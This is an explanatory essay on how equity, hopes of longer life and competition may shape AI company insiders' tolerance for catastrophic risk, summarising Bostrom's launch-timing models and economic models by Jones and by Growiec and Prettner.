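# The personal stakes of AI builders and their tolerance for risk

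## What a personal stake is and how it could change a person's tolerance for risk

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of their leaders and researchers think such systems could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The builders (founders, executives, researchers and engineers) also stand to gain a great deal if the technology succeeds. Critics suspect this makes them too willing to move fast, while defenders reply that builders have as much to lose from a catastrophe as anyone else.

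Suppose an engineer helps decide whether a new model is ready for release, and much of her pay has come as shares in the company. Colleagues who tested the model have seen behaviour they cannot explain, and they want three more months. If the company waits, a rival may release a model first and her shares will fall. If the company goes ahead and the model proves dangerous enough, she dies along with everyone else. She believes the most likely outcome is that nothing terrible happens and her shares go up.

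The engineer is invented, but her pay is ordinary for the industry. AI companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity (ownership in the company), including the people who decide whether a model is safe to release, according to the essay *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*. Equity would probably lose value if a company stopped releasing models, so anyone whose job is to warn of danger could lose a lot of money by doing so. Investors also watch for delays, and an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* suggested that they look out for safeguards strong enough to slow releases. But the engineer's shares also give her some reason to be careful, because a release that leads to lawsuits could lower the share price as much as a late release could. The exception is a catastrophe so severe that it leaves no market in which the share price could fall.

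### What builders stand to gain

A personal stake is anything a builder personally stands to gain or lose depending on how AI development goes. Builders with a stake are insiders, and members of the public without one are outsiders. The three most important stakes are equity, a longer life, and early access to the technology.

Equity comes in several forms. A share is part ownership of the company. An option is a right to buy a share later at a preset price, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share at a later date. Equity usually vests, meaning that it becomes the employee's own, only after a period of service or an event such as a stock-market listing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, had been there four months when vesting required six, as Mills (2026) reported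 in *Scoop*. He left with no Anthropic equity, but he still had a financial stake in the industry because he held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

After a company lists, its employees and large shareholders often have to wait longer to sell, under lock-up agreements that bar sales for a set time, commonly 180 days. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, staggered its lock-up. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), directors, officers and staff other than the founders could sell some shares on the first day, more shares can be sold between mid-December and early February, and the rest can be sold in batches over the next year. Someone who can first sell in February has a strong reason to care about the price that month and less reason to care about a problem that surfaces in the summer, unless she plans to keep her shares.

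The prospect of a longer life is also a personal stake, though it is harder to compare with money. If AI speeds up medical research enough, people now alive could live much longer, and the timing matters more to someone of seventy than to someone of twenty-five. Outsiders would want longer lives too, so this stake distinguishes builders only if they believe more firmly that AI will extend lives, or would get the treatments sooner.

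Early access is a stake in its own right. It means using an AI system, or what the system makes possible, before the public can. The benefit might be a better programming assistant for a few months. With a much stronger system, it might be a head start in business or research, or a say in what the system does first.

Status is a lesser fourth stake, along with the wish to be present at a historic event. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists a positive self-image and a desire for power, as well as money, among the interests that could blind developers to danger. The writer Jasmine Sun heard a similar mixture when she talked off the record with researchers at the leading companies. Zershaaneh Qureshi summarised their motives as ranging from real optimism about humanity, through a belief that the technology is coming regardless, to the hope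 of building a worthy successor to our species. Some feared a "permanent underclass" of people stuck at the bottom once AI could do their work. For anyone with that fear, equity is partly insurance. Sun told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that she would talk for an hour with a researcher who might be a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger. This method is good for finding out which motives exist, but not how common they are.

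### How likely, and how likely is too likely

A person's risk estimate is how likely she thinks catastrophe is. Her risk tolerance is the probability of catastrophe she would accept for a given benefit. Her acceptable-risk threshold is the level of risk at which going ahead and not going ahead look equally good to her. She goes ahead if her estimate is below that threshold.

Suppose one manager estimates the risk of a launch at 1% and would accept up to 2%, while another estimates it at 15% and would accept up to 20%. Both go ahead with the launch. If new evidence showed that the true risk was 5%, the first manager would stop and the second would be reassured. The second manager's problem, if there is one, is how much risk he will accept. A personal stake could lower a manager's estimate of the risk or raise the level he will accept, and an observer who sees only the launch cannot tell which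 happened.

Public statements about the danger don't show how much risk a builder tolerates either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and his company goes on building. This doesn't mean that he tolerates a risk of at least 10%, because his figure covers what every developer in the world might do, while his own decision changes only how much Anthropic adds to or reduces the danger. Someone who believes that less careful rivals would build the same systems anyway could put the total risk at 25% and still think that his company lowers it. To measure Amodei's tolerance, one would need his estimates of the risk if Anthropic continues and the risk if it stops.

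### Four routes from a stake to a riskier choice

A stake could change what a builder gains, what she believes, who holds her job in the first place, or what people in that job dare to say.

The gain is the simplest of these. The engineer's view of the danger doesn't change, but success is now worth more to her, so she accepts more risk to get it. She can do this without deceiving herself, because what is best for a shareholder can differ from what is best for the world. William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, concluded that decisions carrying some risk of disaster should never rest only with people who have vast amounts of money or power at stake. Anthropic's structure reflects a related idea. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, describes a trust of "financially disinterested" trustees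 who can generally elect a majority of the company's board. This is good evidence that the company thinks financial interest could matter, or that it wants to reassure people who think so, but it is not evidence of how far equity sways anyone. To measure that, researchers could compare people who give the same odds of disaster but hold different amounts of equity, and see whether they decide differently about a delay. Following the same people before and after they sell their shares would be better still.

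A personal stake could also, more subtly, change what a person believes about the risk. Motivated reasoning is judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one would like to be true, and the person doing it feels sincere. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it "may" be at work among AI developers. They cite a 1990 paper by the psychologist Ziva Kunda for the general tendency but offer no measurements from AI companies. Saunders thinks people who have put years into building something and making it safe cannot be trusted to think critically about how it might go wrong, whatever their pay. If he is right, paying them in cash instead of shares would leave much of the bias in place. He also expects the first AI catastrophe to come from someone who miscalculated the risk or disbelieved in it, rather than from someone who worked it out and ignored it, which would make mistaken belief a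 bigger worry than the pursuit of gain.

A personal stake can also distort beliefs about competitors, so a builder who thinks the risk of extinction is high can still exaggerate how close the competition is. Coxon described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and about China as one of the things that help justify pushing ahead. The best evidence of distortion would come from giving people the same facts but different stakes and seeing whether their estimates diverge. Inside a company, one sign would be staff who scrutinize alarming test results but accept reassuring ones without question.

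Selection can change a workforce's tolerance for risk even if nobody in it changes their mind. People who already think the danger is small, or who like taking risks, may be more likely to join an AI company and stay. Saunders recalls a discussion at OpenAI of the company's draft rules for dangerous models, in which a senior executive asked, in effect, whether they might ever want to deploy a system in the most severe risk category. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release such systems unless the risk could be reduced, and OpenAI made the commitment. Many of those who spoke up, perhaps all, later left. Departures like these would leave behind a workforce more relaxed about risk. Selection can also make a workforce more cautious, since some people join because they are frightened and want to help. To find out which effect is stronger, a researcher would have to record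 people's views before they joined and again as they left, and compare them with the views of those who turned the job down.

A personal stake can also discourage people from speaking about risk. When Saunders resigned, OpenAI gave him and others agreements that threatened them with the loss of vested equity if they said anything negative about the company. It kept the agreements secret from current staff and rolled them back only after they became public and pressure grew. Some people spoke anyway. In June 2024, nine current and former employees signed an open letter that accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing". One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, signed although the company had at first attached conditions to his equity, according to the labour-law blog OnLabor. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger,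 who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Comparing what staff say under their own names with what they say anonymously, or what they say before and after their shares are safe, would show how much they hold back. Equity is only part of the reason for silence, because people who speak out also risk their salary and the goodwill of colleagues.

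### Why a correlation would not settle it

Suppose a survey found that employees with more equity gave lower odds of catastrophe. Owning the shares might have made them optimistic. But optimists might also stay longer and so collect more shares, or accept shares when a pessimist would ask for cash. Employees with more equity might be as worried as everyone else but less willing to admit it in a survey. They might also have learned more about the risk by working there longer, so their lower estimates might be more accurate.

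Finding no correlation between people's stakes and their risk estimates would not show that the stakes have no effect. If equity affects people only by increasing what they stand to gain, it raises the risk they will accept without changing their estimates, so a survey of estimates would not detect the effect. The direction of any bias in public statements is also uncertain. Many people think that companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, and Coxon felt the need to insist that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". If those people were right, shareholders would have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

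The same ambiguity arises when people argue from what staff believe. In the comments on *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, one reader could not understand why most staff at the AI companies did not take their own leaders' warnings of extinction seriously, and wondered if a taboo kept them silent about it. Another thought it quite normal, since leaders everywhere struggle to make employees believe particular things. That explanation does not require a personal stake. Selection could also explain the staff's views, if the companies hired people who came for the engineering.

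An experiment could separate the routes, though it is unlikely to happen. A company would replace all its equity overnight with cash of the same value, unaffected by the share price. If the gain had been driving decisions, staff would immediately become more willing to delay, with no change in their estimates. Motivated reasoning would probably fade more slowly, as people reconsidered evidence they had dismissed. Staff who no longer feared for their shares would start saying things they had believed all along. Changes due to selection would barely show until the next few rounds of hiring.

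### The case that stakes explain little

The engineer in the opening example and her family would die too, and her shares would be no use to them. This distinguishes AI from the usual case of a polluter who lives upstream of the damage. Sharing the danger does not make insiders and outsiders equally cautious, because two people with the same amount to lose can still have different amounts to gain. But the difference in caution may be small, because more money adds little to a person's life past a certain level of wealth, and they might well refuse to risk their life for it.

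Many builders were also afraid of AI before they owned any of it. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and helped found OpenAI later that year. Saunders's team at OpenAI existed to prepare for the problems that the company's success would bring. Owning equity doesn't always make people optimistic, either. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) mentions a colleague of Coxon's who, while Anthropic was preparing its listing, put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Such people are hard to explain if stakes simply produce optimism, but easier to explain if stakes raise the risk a person will accept, because a person can accept a risk they believe is high.

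Competition may be the strongest alternative explanation for builders' tolerance for risk. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," Coxon said, though he added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Anthropic concedes in its filing that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may outrun its safety measures, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the same filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone and will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. Even an employee with no shares could decide that a dangerous step is worth taking because it would be worse for someone else to win. Bengio and colleagues compare the race to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when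 two governments pushed the world towards nuclear war for a strategic advantage. Officials in those governments had no shares at stake, although they did have power to lose.

Both explanations can be true at once, with competition giving a company a reason to hurry and a personal stake making that reason look better than it is. Observing a company with a comfortable lead would help to separate them. Saunders thinks a developer should write down in advance the conditions under which it would stop racing, and one of his conditions is a lead big enough to make further haste unnecessary. A company that hurried only because of its rivals ought to slow down once it had such a lead. If it didn't, competition would no longer explain its pace, and the stakes of the people in charge would deserve closer scrutiny.

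## Models of how the hope of a longer life changes the risk worth taking

A longer life is the stake that builders most clearly share with outsiders. The possible gain and the danger can be weighed by calculation, because both are measured in years of life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), calculated in detail when people alive today should want superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than any human) to be launched. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such a system could cure ageing and most disease. He therefore compares the launch to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the more usual comparison with Russian roulette.

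His models take a person-affecting view, on which a decision matters only through its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. If everyone dies, the loss is the remaining life of the people now living, and the generations who would have followed them don't count.

### Now or never

In the simplest model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence today or never. Bostrom assumes that the average living person would live another 40 years without it. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years of life. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

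Call the probability of failure x. Launching offers a 1 − x chance of 1,400 years, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 0.97. On these assumptions, a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would still raise the average person's life expectancy from 40 years to 140.

The general version uses annual mortality, the chance of dying in a given year. If mortality stays constant at m, life expectancy is 1/m. Write m₀ for mortality before the launch and m₁ for mortality after a success, and let q₀ and q₁ stand for how good a year of life is before and after. Launching is worthwhile if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, which rearranges to

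x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

With q₀ equal to q₁, m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the threshold is again 97%. Making life after the launch twice as good raises it only to 98.6%. The length of the new life matters far more. If success added 20 years instead of 1,360, the threshold would fall to 33%.

The 97% also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as fully as next year. Many people give distant years less weight, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3% a year, the middle rate in Bostrom's paper, a year of life loses about half its weight for every 23 years it lies in the future. When mortality is constant, discounting has the same effect as adding 3 percentage points to the annual chance of dying, m, so the value of a life becomes 1/(m + 0.03). The 1,400-year life is then worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or about 32.6 discounted years.

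The value of the life at risk depends on how much of it is left:

- Someone with 50 years left has constant mortality of 1/50, or 2%. Her remaining life is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.03) = 20 discounted years, and her threshold is 1 − 20/32.6, about 39%.
- Someone with 40 years left has mortality of 2.5%. His remaining life is worth 1/0.055 = 18.2 discounted years, and his threshold is about 44%.
- Someone with 15 years left has mortality of 6.7%. Her remaining life is worth 1/0.0967 = 10.3 discounted years, and her threshold is about 68%.

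Without discounting, the thresholds for the first and last of these people would be 96% and 99%, so age would hardly matter. Age matters more with discounting because it reduces the value of a longer life until it is comparable with what each person already has, and older people have less to lose.

People also dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, even though the average number of years left would stay the same. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year add slightly less value than the one before, at a rate taken from studies in health economics. The highest risk worth accepting for someone with 40 years left then falls from 44% to about 35%, which is still very high.

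### Now or later

A company can almost always delay launching an AI system by a year instead of abandoning it, and its researchers may make the system safer in that time. On the person-affecting view, the drawback of waiting is that some people now alive will die before the launch.

Suppose the risk is p and is falling at a rate of −p′ a year (p′ is negative, so −p′ is the speed of improvement). A short wait raises the chance of a successful launch at the rate −p′. It also exposes a person to her own mortality, m, and if she dies while waiting she loses the 1 − p chance she had of benefiting. Leaving aside the small value of the extra months of ordinary life, waiting pays as long as

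−p′ / (1 − p) > m

Suppose the risk from a launch is 10% now and falls by a fifth each year, to 8% after one year and 6.4% after two. At the start it is falling by about 2.2 percentage points a year. Dividing 2.2 by 0.9, the chance of surviving a launch now, gives about 2.5, so someone whose annual mortality is 2.5% is close to break-even between launching and waiting. If the launch happens now, she has a 90% chance of surviving to benefit from it. If it happens in a year, her chance is 97.5% × 92%, or 89.7%. Bostrom's exact formula, which also counts the ordinary life she enjoys while she waits, gives an optimal delay of about five weeks.

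Someone with annual mortality of 0.2% should wait much longer. Her chance of surviving to benefit is 91.8% if the launch comes in a year, and it keeps rising with delay for nearly 11 years, when the launch risk has fallen to about 0.9%. At that point, another year of safety work would reduce the launch risk by about as much as her chance of dying during that year. If her mortality had doubled to 0.4% in the meantime, she would want to stop waiting after about eight years.

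Bostrom's formulas give a threshold for each question. The table below uses a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by a fifth each year.

| Years of life left | Constant annual mortality | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never | Highest risk at which launching today beats waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0% | 39% | 7% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 44% | 9% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 68% | 21% |

A person with 40 years left who would accept a 44% risk rather than live without superintelligence should still want a delay whenever today's risk is above 9%. The 44% figure is the most risk that person would accept if the only alternative were never having superintelligence, so it isn't a reason to hurry when waiting is an option.

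The prospect of a better life after the launch also adds only limited reason for haste. If that life were twice as good, the same person's now-or-never threshold would rise from 44% to 72%, but the threshold for launching today would rise only from 9% to 14%. Even an infinitely good life could not push it above 20%, because a better life also makes it more important to protect the chance of reaching it. Bostrom notes that past a certain point, only the risk of dying before the launch and the risk of the launch going wrong matter.

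The best time to launch depends on how fast safety improves, and the wait is longest when the rate is neither very slow nor very fast. With an initial risk of 50% and no discounting, if safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch at once, because a delay barely reduces the risk. At 10% a year the best wait is about nine years, and at 50% a year it is about four, since most of the risk is gone by then. Discounting at 3% lengthens the nine-year wait to about eleven, because the centuries gained count for less. But if life after the launch is twice as good, the wait shrinks to less than seven years. In the model, never launching is best only if the initial risk is extremely high and safety barely improves.

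Safety work is unlikely to proceed at a steady pace, however. Bostrom expects it to move fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can study the system itself instead of its weaker predecessors, and to slow once they have fixed the easier problems. His more elaborate models therefore often favour being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full release.

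That applies to the engineer whose colleagues wanted three more months of testing. The hope of a longer life gives almost nobody a reason to refuse that delay. Suppose the risk is 10% and, during this early period, safety work reduces it at a rate of 70% a year, as in Bostrom's scenarios. Three months would bring it down to about 7.4%. Even someone with annual mortality of 2.5% should want the delay, because her chance of dying in those three months is 0.6%.

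Bostrom also models safety tests, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing, rather than set a launch date in advance. He notes that tests help little unless the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results. A builder who explains away failures because of a personal stake would lose much of the benefit.

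### When mortality rises with age

Bostrom's models set a person's chance of dying at 1/40 every year, although real mortality is low in youth and climbs with age. The only change he allows before launch is a single jump or drop when the technology becomes available. He says the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, but he doesn't calculate separate dates for them.

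Assuming constant mortality makes the now-or-never thresholds too high. It implies that many people with a life expectancy of 40 years will die within the next ten, when most of them will live for decades. At the opposite extreme, a person certain to live exactly 40 more years has a remaining life worth 23.3 discounted years instead of 18.2, and her threshold is 28% instead of 44%. The threshold for a real person with a life expectancy of 40 years lies between 28% and 44%.

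The effect on waiting is larger. A young engineer's chance of dying next year is a small fraction of the 2% that the table assigns to someone with 50 years left. According to Bostrom, people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries face annual mortality of 0.05% to 0.08%, the level he expects for everyone after a successful launch. The launch would therefore not reduce a 22-year-old's chance of dying next year. Unless life after the launch is better in other ways, she should wait for any improvement in safety, however small, until ageing raises her risk of dying enough to make waiting a worse choice.

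A young engineer and an older executive could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about when to release it. If release carries a 10% risk that falls by a fifth with each year of waiting, an executive whose annual mortality is 2.5% has almost no personal reason to wait, while the engineer has reason to wait a decade or more. But only someone quite old or ill has mortality that high. At 1%, the executive should still want to wait nearly four years. If a healthy, middle-aged leader is in a hurry, there must be some other explanation, such as competition, an expectation that safety work will achieve little, or a belief that life after release will be far better.

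Concern for family can change the launch date a person prefers. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and a young researcher might prefer an earlier one because his parents are ill. Bostrom guesses that such concerns roughly cancel out across the population, but they may not among the few people who make the decision.

Bostrom also concludes that giving extra weight to the worse off would favour an earlier launch, because poor and sick people have less to lose, and sick and elderly people are less able to wait for better odds. He rejects the view that a person who has lived about seventy years has had a full life and gains little from more, which would favour a later launch. He suspects that extra years seem less valuable because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the technology would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and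 over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

Bostrom calculates for the average living person and sets aside the "disproportionate profits and glory" that participants in a successful launch might receive. In his model, a builder and an outsider have the same threshold for acceptable risk if they share the same age, health, beliefs and access to treatment. Bostrom even worries that decision-makers could be too patient. If the people with influence over a launch are never very old or very sick, each new group might find it in its interest to delay, while others die waiting.

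Bostrom cites a 2021 timing model by Binder that concerns humanity's survival instead of an individual's. It weighs the one-off danger of superintelligence against the background danger of extinction from other causes, such as war or engineered disease. The waiting rule is the same, except that the chance of extinction from these causes replaces a person's mortality. If that chance were 0.1% a year and the AI risk fell by a fifth annually, humanity should wait until the AI risk was below half a percent. The person with 2.5% mortality would stop waiting at almost 10%. A decision-maker concerned only with his own survival would therefore accept about twenty times as much risk as is best for the survival of the species.

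### More wealth and more years

Economists have asked a similar question about a wider set of benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (working paper 2023, journal version 2024) weighed extinction against faster economic growth. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1 (logarithmic utility, a standard assumption in economics), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling however rich people become.

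Jones first imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption of $40,000. Each further year of AI trades a 1% chance of extinction for 10% more consumption, which is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. With logarithmic utility, people should stop after 40 years, when they consume 55 times as much as today and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start.

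In a second model the danger comes all at once, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting. He also considers a case in which AI halves annual mortality from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| What AI brings | Nearly logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, same mortality | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, mortality halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
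| Infinite consumption, same mortality | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, mortality halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

For the more cautious people in the last two columns, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, while a longer life justifies a risk of more than 25%. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction because both change the chance of being alive, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. The discounted version of Bostrom's formula gives nearly the same answer. At Jones's effective discount rate of 1%, halving mortality justifies a risk of 1 − (0.005 + 0.01)/(0.01 + 0.01), or 25%, even with no gain in wealth.

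Jones expects rich people to be much less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher consumption. At a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes ten times the American average values a year of life at 69 times her annual consumption, while the average person values it at six times theirs. Builders who are already wealthy should therefore hardly be tempted to risk death for more wealth, though they could still be tempted to risk it for a longer life.

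Growiec and Prettner (2026) reached a much more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They too compare a world of rapid growth with the danger that AI kills everyone, and ask how much risk a planner acting on humanity's behalf would accept. In their main case, with growth of 30% a year, a 3% discount rate and risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The limit falls to about one in 87,000 at a risk aversion of 2 and rises to 45% with logarithmic utility.

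Risk aversion alone can't explain the gap between the two papers, because at the same level of risk aversion Jones finds a threshold of nearly 5% and Growiec and Prettner find almost none. The papers differ in how close they place people today to the ceiling on wellbeing. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. With risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, while Jones uses six. People that close to the ceiling would gain almost nothing from growth, so they would risk very little for it. Putting Jones's value of life into Growiec and Prettner's formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

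Jones's value is easier to defend, since it comes from standard estimates of what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. But these estimates may be a poor guide to the risk of extinction. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people consider the first much worse.

The other difference is longevity, which Growiec and Prettner's main calculations leave out. In response to Jones, they suppose that AI reduces the chance of human extinction from other causes, and argue that this chance is already too small for the benefit to matter much. That is a good answer for a planner who cares about humanity's survival, but the benefit in Jones's model was fewer individual deaths, which are common. In the discounted version of Bostrom's model, a person who gains nothing from extra wealth can still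 have a threshold of 44%, purely because she wants to live longer.

Growiec and Prettner expect the choice to fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, whose public appearances and careers suggest to them an "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". They treat their calculations with low risk aversion as a partial picture of that situation. Moving from their main case to the logarithmic one, which assumes less risk aversion, raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to 45%, with no change in the danger or the benefits. The result could therefore depend heavily on the decision-maker's attitude to risk, but they haven't measured that attitude in any actual leader.

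### Objections to Bostrom's model

The first objection is to ignoring future generations, since even modest concern for them can change the recommendation a great deal. One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested testing the case where people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. If the risk starts at 50%, safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, and there is no discounting, the purely self-interested choice is to wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32%. With the sacrifice, the wait grows to nearly 22 years and the risk at launch falls to about 16%.

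Bostrom told his readers that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics and worth working out separately. He added that governments already come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

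Another critic challenged the 97% figure by imagining a launch that was certain to kill 97% of the population and give the survivors 1,400 years each. In the simple model this is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies, but most people would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading, because the calculation shows only that life expectancy rises under certain assumptions. It leaves out how the benefits are distributed and people's aversion to gambling with their lives. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected outcomes were the same. His warning is fair, but his paper encourages the misreading, because its first two tables present these thresholds under the title "Acceptable AI-risk".

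Some readers thought Bostrom had neglected other ways to live longer, such as medical research without superintelligence, or preserving the bodies of the dead in the hope of reviving them. In the paper, he agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer delay. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would lead to no more deaths among them than a wait of less than ten years does now. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his recommended dates could be too early for anyone optimistic about medicine.

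People also care about things other than how long they live. They may want their children to grow up, the world to carry on after them, or a society they can still understand. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks that launching anyway, on the ground that people have misunderstood their own interests, would be unacceptable paternalism. Bostrom accepts that people have other preferences, and his paper discusses love for children and parents, but his calculations include only the length and quality of people's own lives.

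Haggstrom's remaining objection is about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step, though he doesn't require unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, although it says that its analysis alone supports no particular policy. The omission matters most when the decision-maker has a personal stake. A patient who chooses risky surgery risks her own life, but a builder who launches a dangerous system also risks the lives of eight billion other people, many of whom would accept less risk than he would.

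## Models of how equity, limited liability and competition change an insider's choice

The hope of a longer life gives insiders and outsiders much the same reasons to take a risk. Equity doesn't, and a very simple model shows how far it could separate them. Let death be worth 0 to the person choosing, life as it is now 1, and life after a success 1 + G, where G is everything she gains from it. If going ahead carries a risk x of killing her, it is worth (1 − x)(1 + G) on average, while staying put is worth 1. Going ahead is the better bet as long as

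x < G / (1 + G)

Suppose an outsider expects AI to make her life 25% better, through cheaper goods and better medicine. Her G is 0.25 and her acceptable-risk threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. An insider expects the same public benefits plus another 0.75 from his shares, so his G is 1 and his threshold is 50%. The two agree about the danger and about how much they value their lives, so the gap of 30 percentage points comes entirely from his personal stake. The stake changes the choice only if the risk is between 20% and 50%, where he would go ahead and she would not.

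The gap narrows as the public benefits grow. If success made everyone's life five times as good, the outsider would accept a risk of 80% and the insider 83%. With the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's simplest model, both would accept about 97%. Equity therefore matters most to a builder who expects fairly modest public benefits. One who expects centuries of extra life for everyone would accept almost as much risk without shares, at least if the only alternative were never having the technology.

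### What a fortune adds to a life

The 0.75 in that example was arbitrary, and money may add much less. Suppose a company's success would raise a recent hire's wealth from $1 million to $44 million and a founder's from $14 billion to $28 billion. The founder's gain is more than 300 times larger in dollars. But under logarithmic utility only the number of doublings matters, and the hire's wealth doubles more than five times while the founder's doubles once.

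Calculating thresholds from the model requires a value for being alive, which Jones's estimate can supply. If the hire spends 4% of her $1 million each year, she consumes $40,000, the same as Jones's average American. Her life is then worth 6 units on the logarithmic scale and the extra wealth adds 3.8, so her threshold is 3.8/9.8, or 39%. The founder's life is worth 15.5 units and the second $14 billion adds only 0.7, so his threshold is about 4%. The table, which counts only the private gain from wealth, also shows the results with a risk aversion of 2.

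| | Wealth before and after success | Threshold with logarithmic utility | Threshold with risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent hire | $1 million to $44 million | 39% | 14% |
| Founder | $14 billion to $28 billion | 4% | 0.0005% |

The founder's threshold is lower because the extra money does less for him, which alone would bring the threshold down to about 10%, and because he has a more comfortable life to lose. On these figures, a new employee with a large unvested grant has a stronger financial reason to gamble than the billionaire who runs the company.

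The hire's 39% threshold is probably too high, because it ignores her salary. If she could count on another $400,000 a year for life, her threshold under logarithmic utility would fall to about 16%. She also rarely decides whether to release a model, so her willingness to gamble affects the company only indirectly, for instance if she keeps quiet about a test result or argues against a delay.

The founder's 4% could be far too low if he wants things that money doesn't buy. Someone who cares about being the person who built the first superintelligence gains as much from that with $14 billion as with nothing. He may also value a say over how the most powerful systems behave more than any amount of consumption, and a recent hire would get little such say. He is still working after his first billion, which is some evidence that consumption isn't his main motive.

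Philanthropy also weakens the argument from diminishing returns. A founder who plans to give his fortune away may think the second $14 billion would do nearly as much good as the first. But if he wants the money for the sake of other people, to be consistent he must also count their deaths in a catastrophe, which lowers his threshold again. Philanthropic aims should make him more willing to gamble only if he cares more about the good he personally does than about how people fare overall.

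### Disasters that leave the shareholders alive

So far failure has meant death. A failed release is more likely to cause something smaller, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, and the shareholders would survive it. They would lose money, but limited liability caps their loss at the value of their shares. The company's creditors can't take their houses or savings.

The economists Jensen and Meckling (1976) explained how limited liability can reward gambling. Suppose a company owes lenders $100 million and can choose between two projects. The safe project will bring in $110 million. The risky one has an even chance of bringing in $200 million or $20 million, which also averages $110 million. After repaying the debt, the shareholders get $10 million from the safe project, but either $100 million or nothing from the risky one, for an average of $50 million. The lenders' average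 return falls from $100 million to $60 million, so the gamble moves $40 million, on average, from the lenders to the shareholders. Jensen and Meckling compare the owner to someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose very little of their own.

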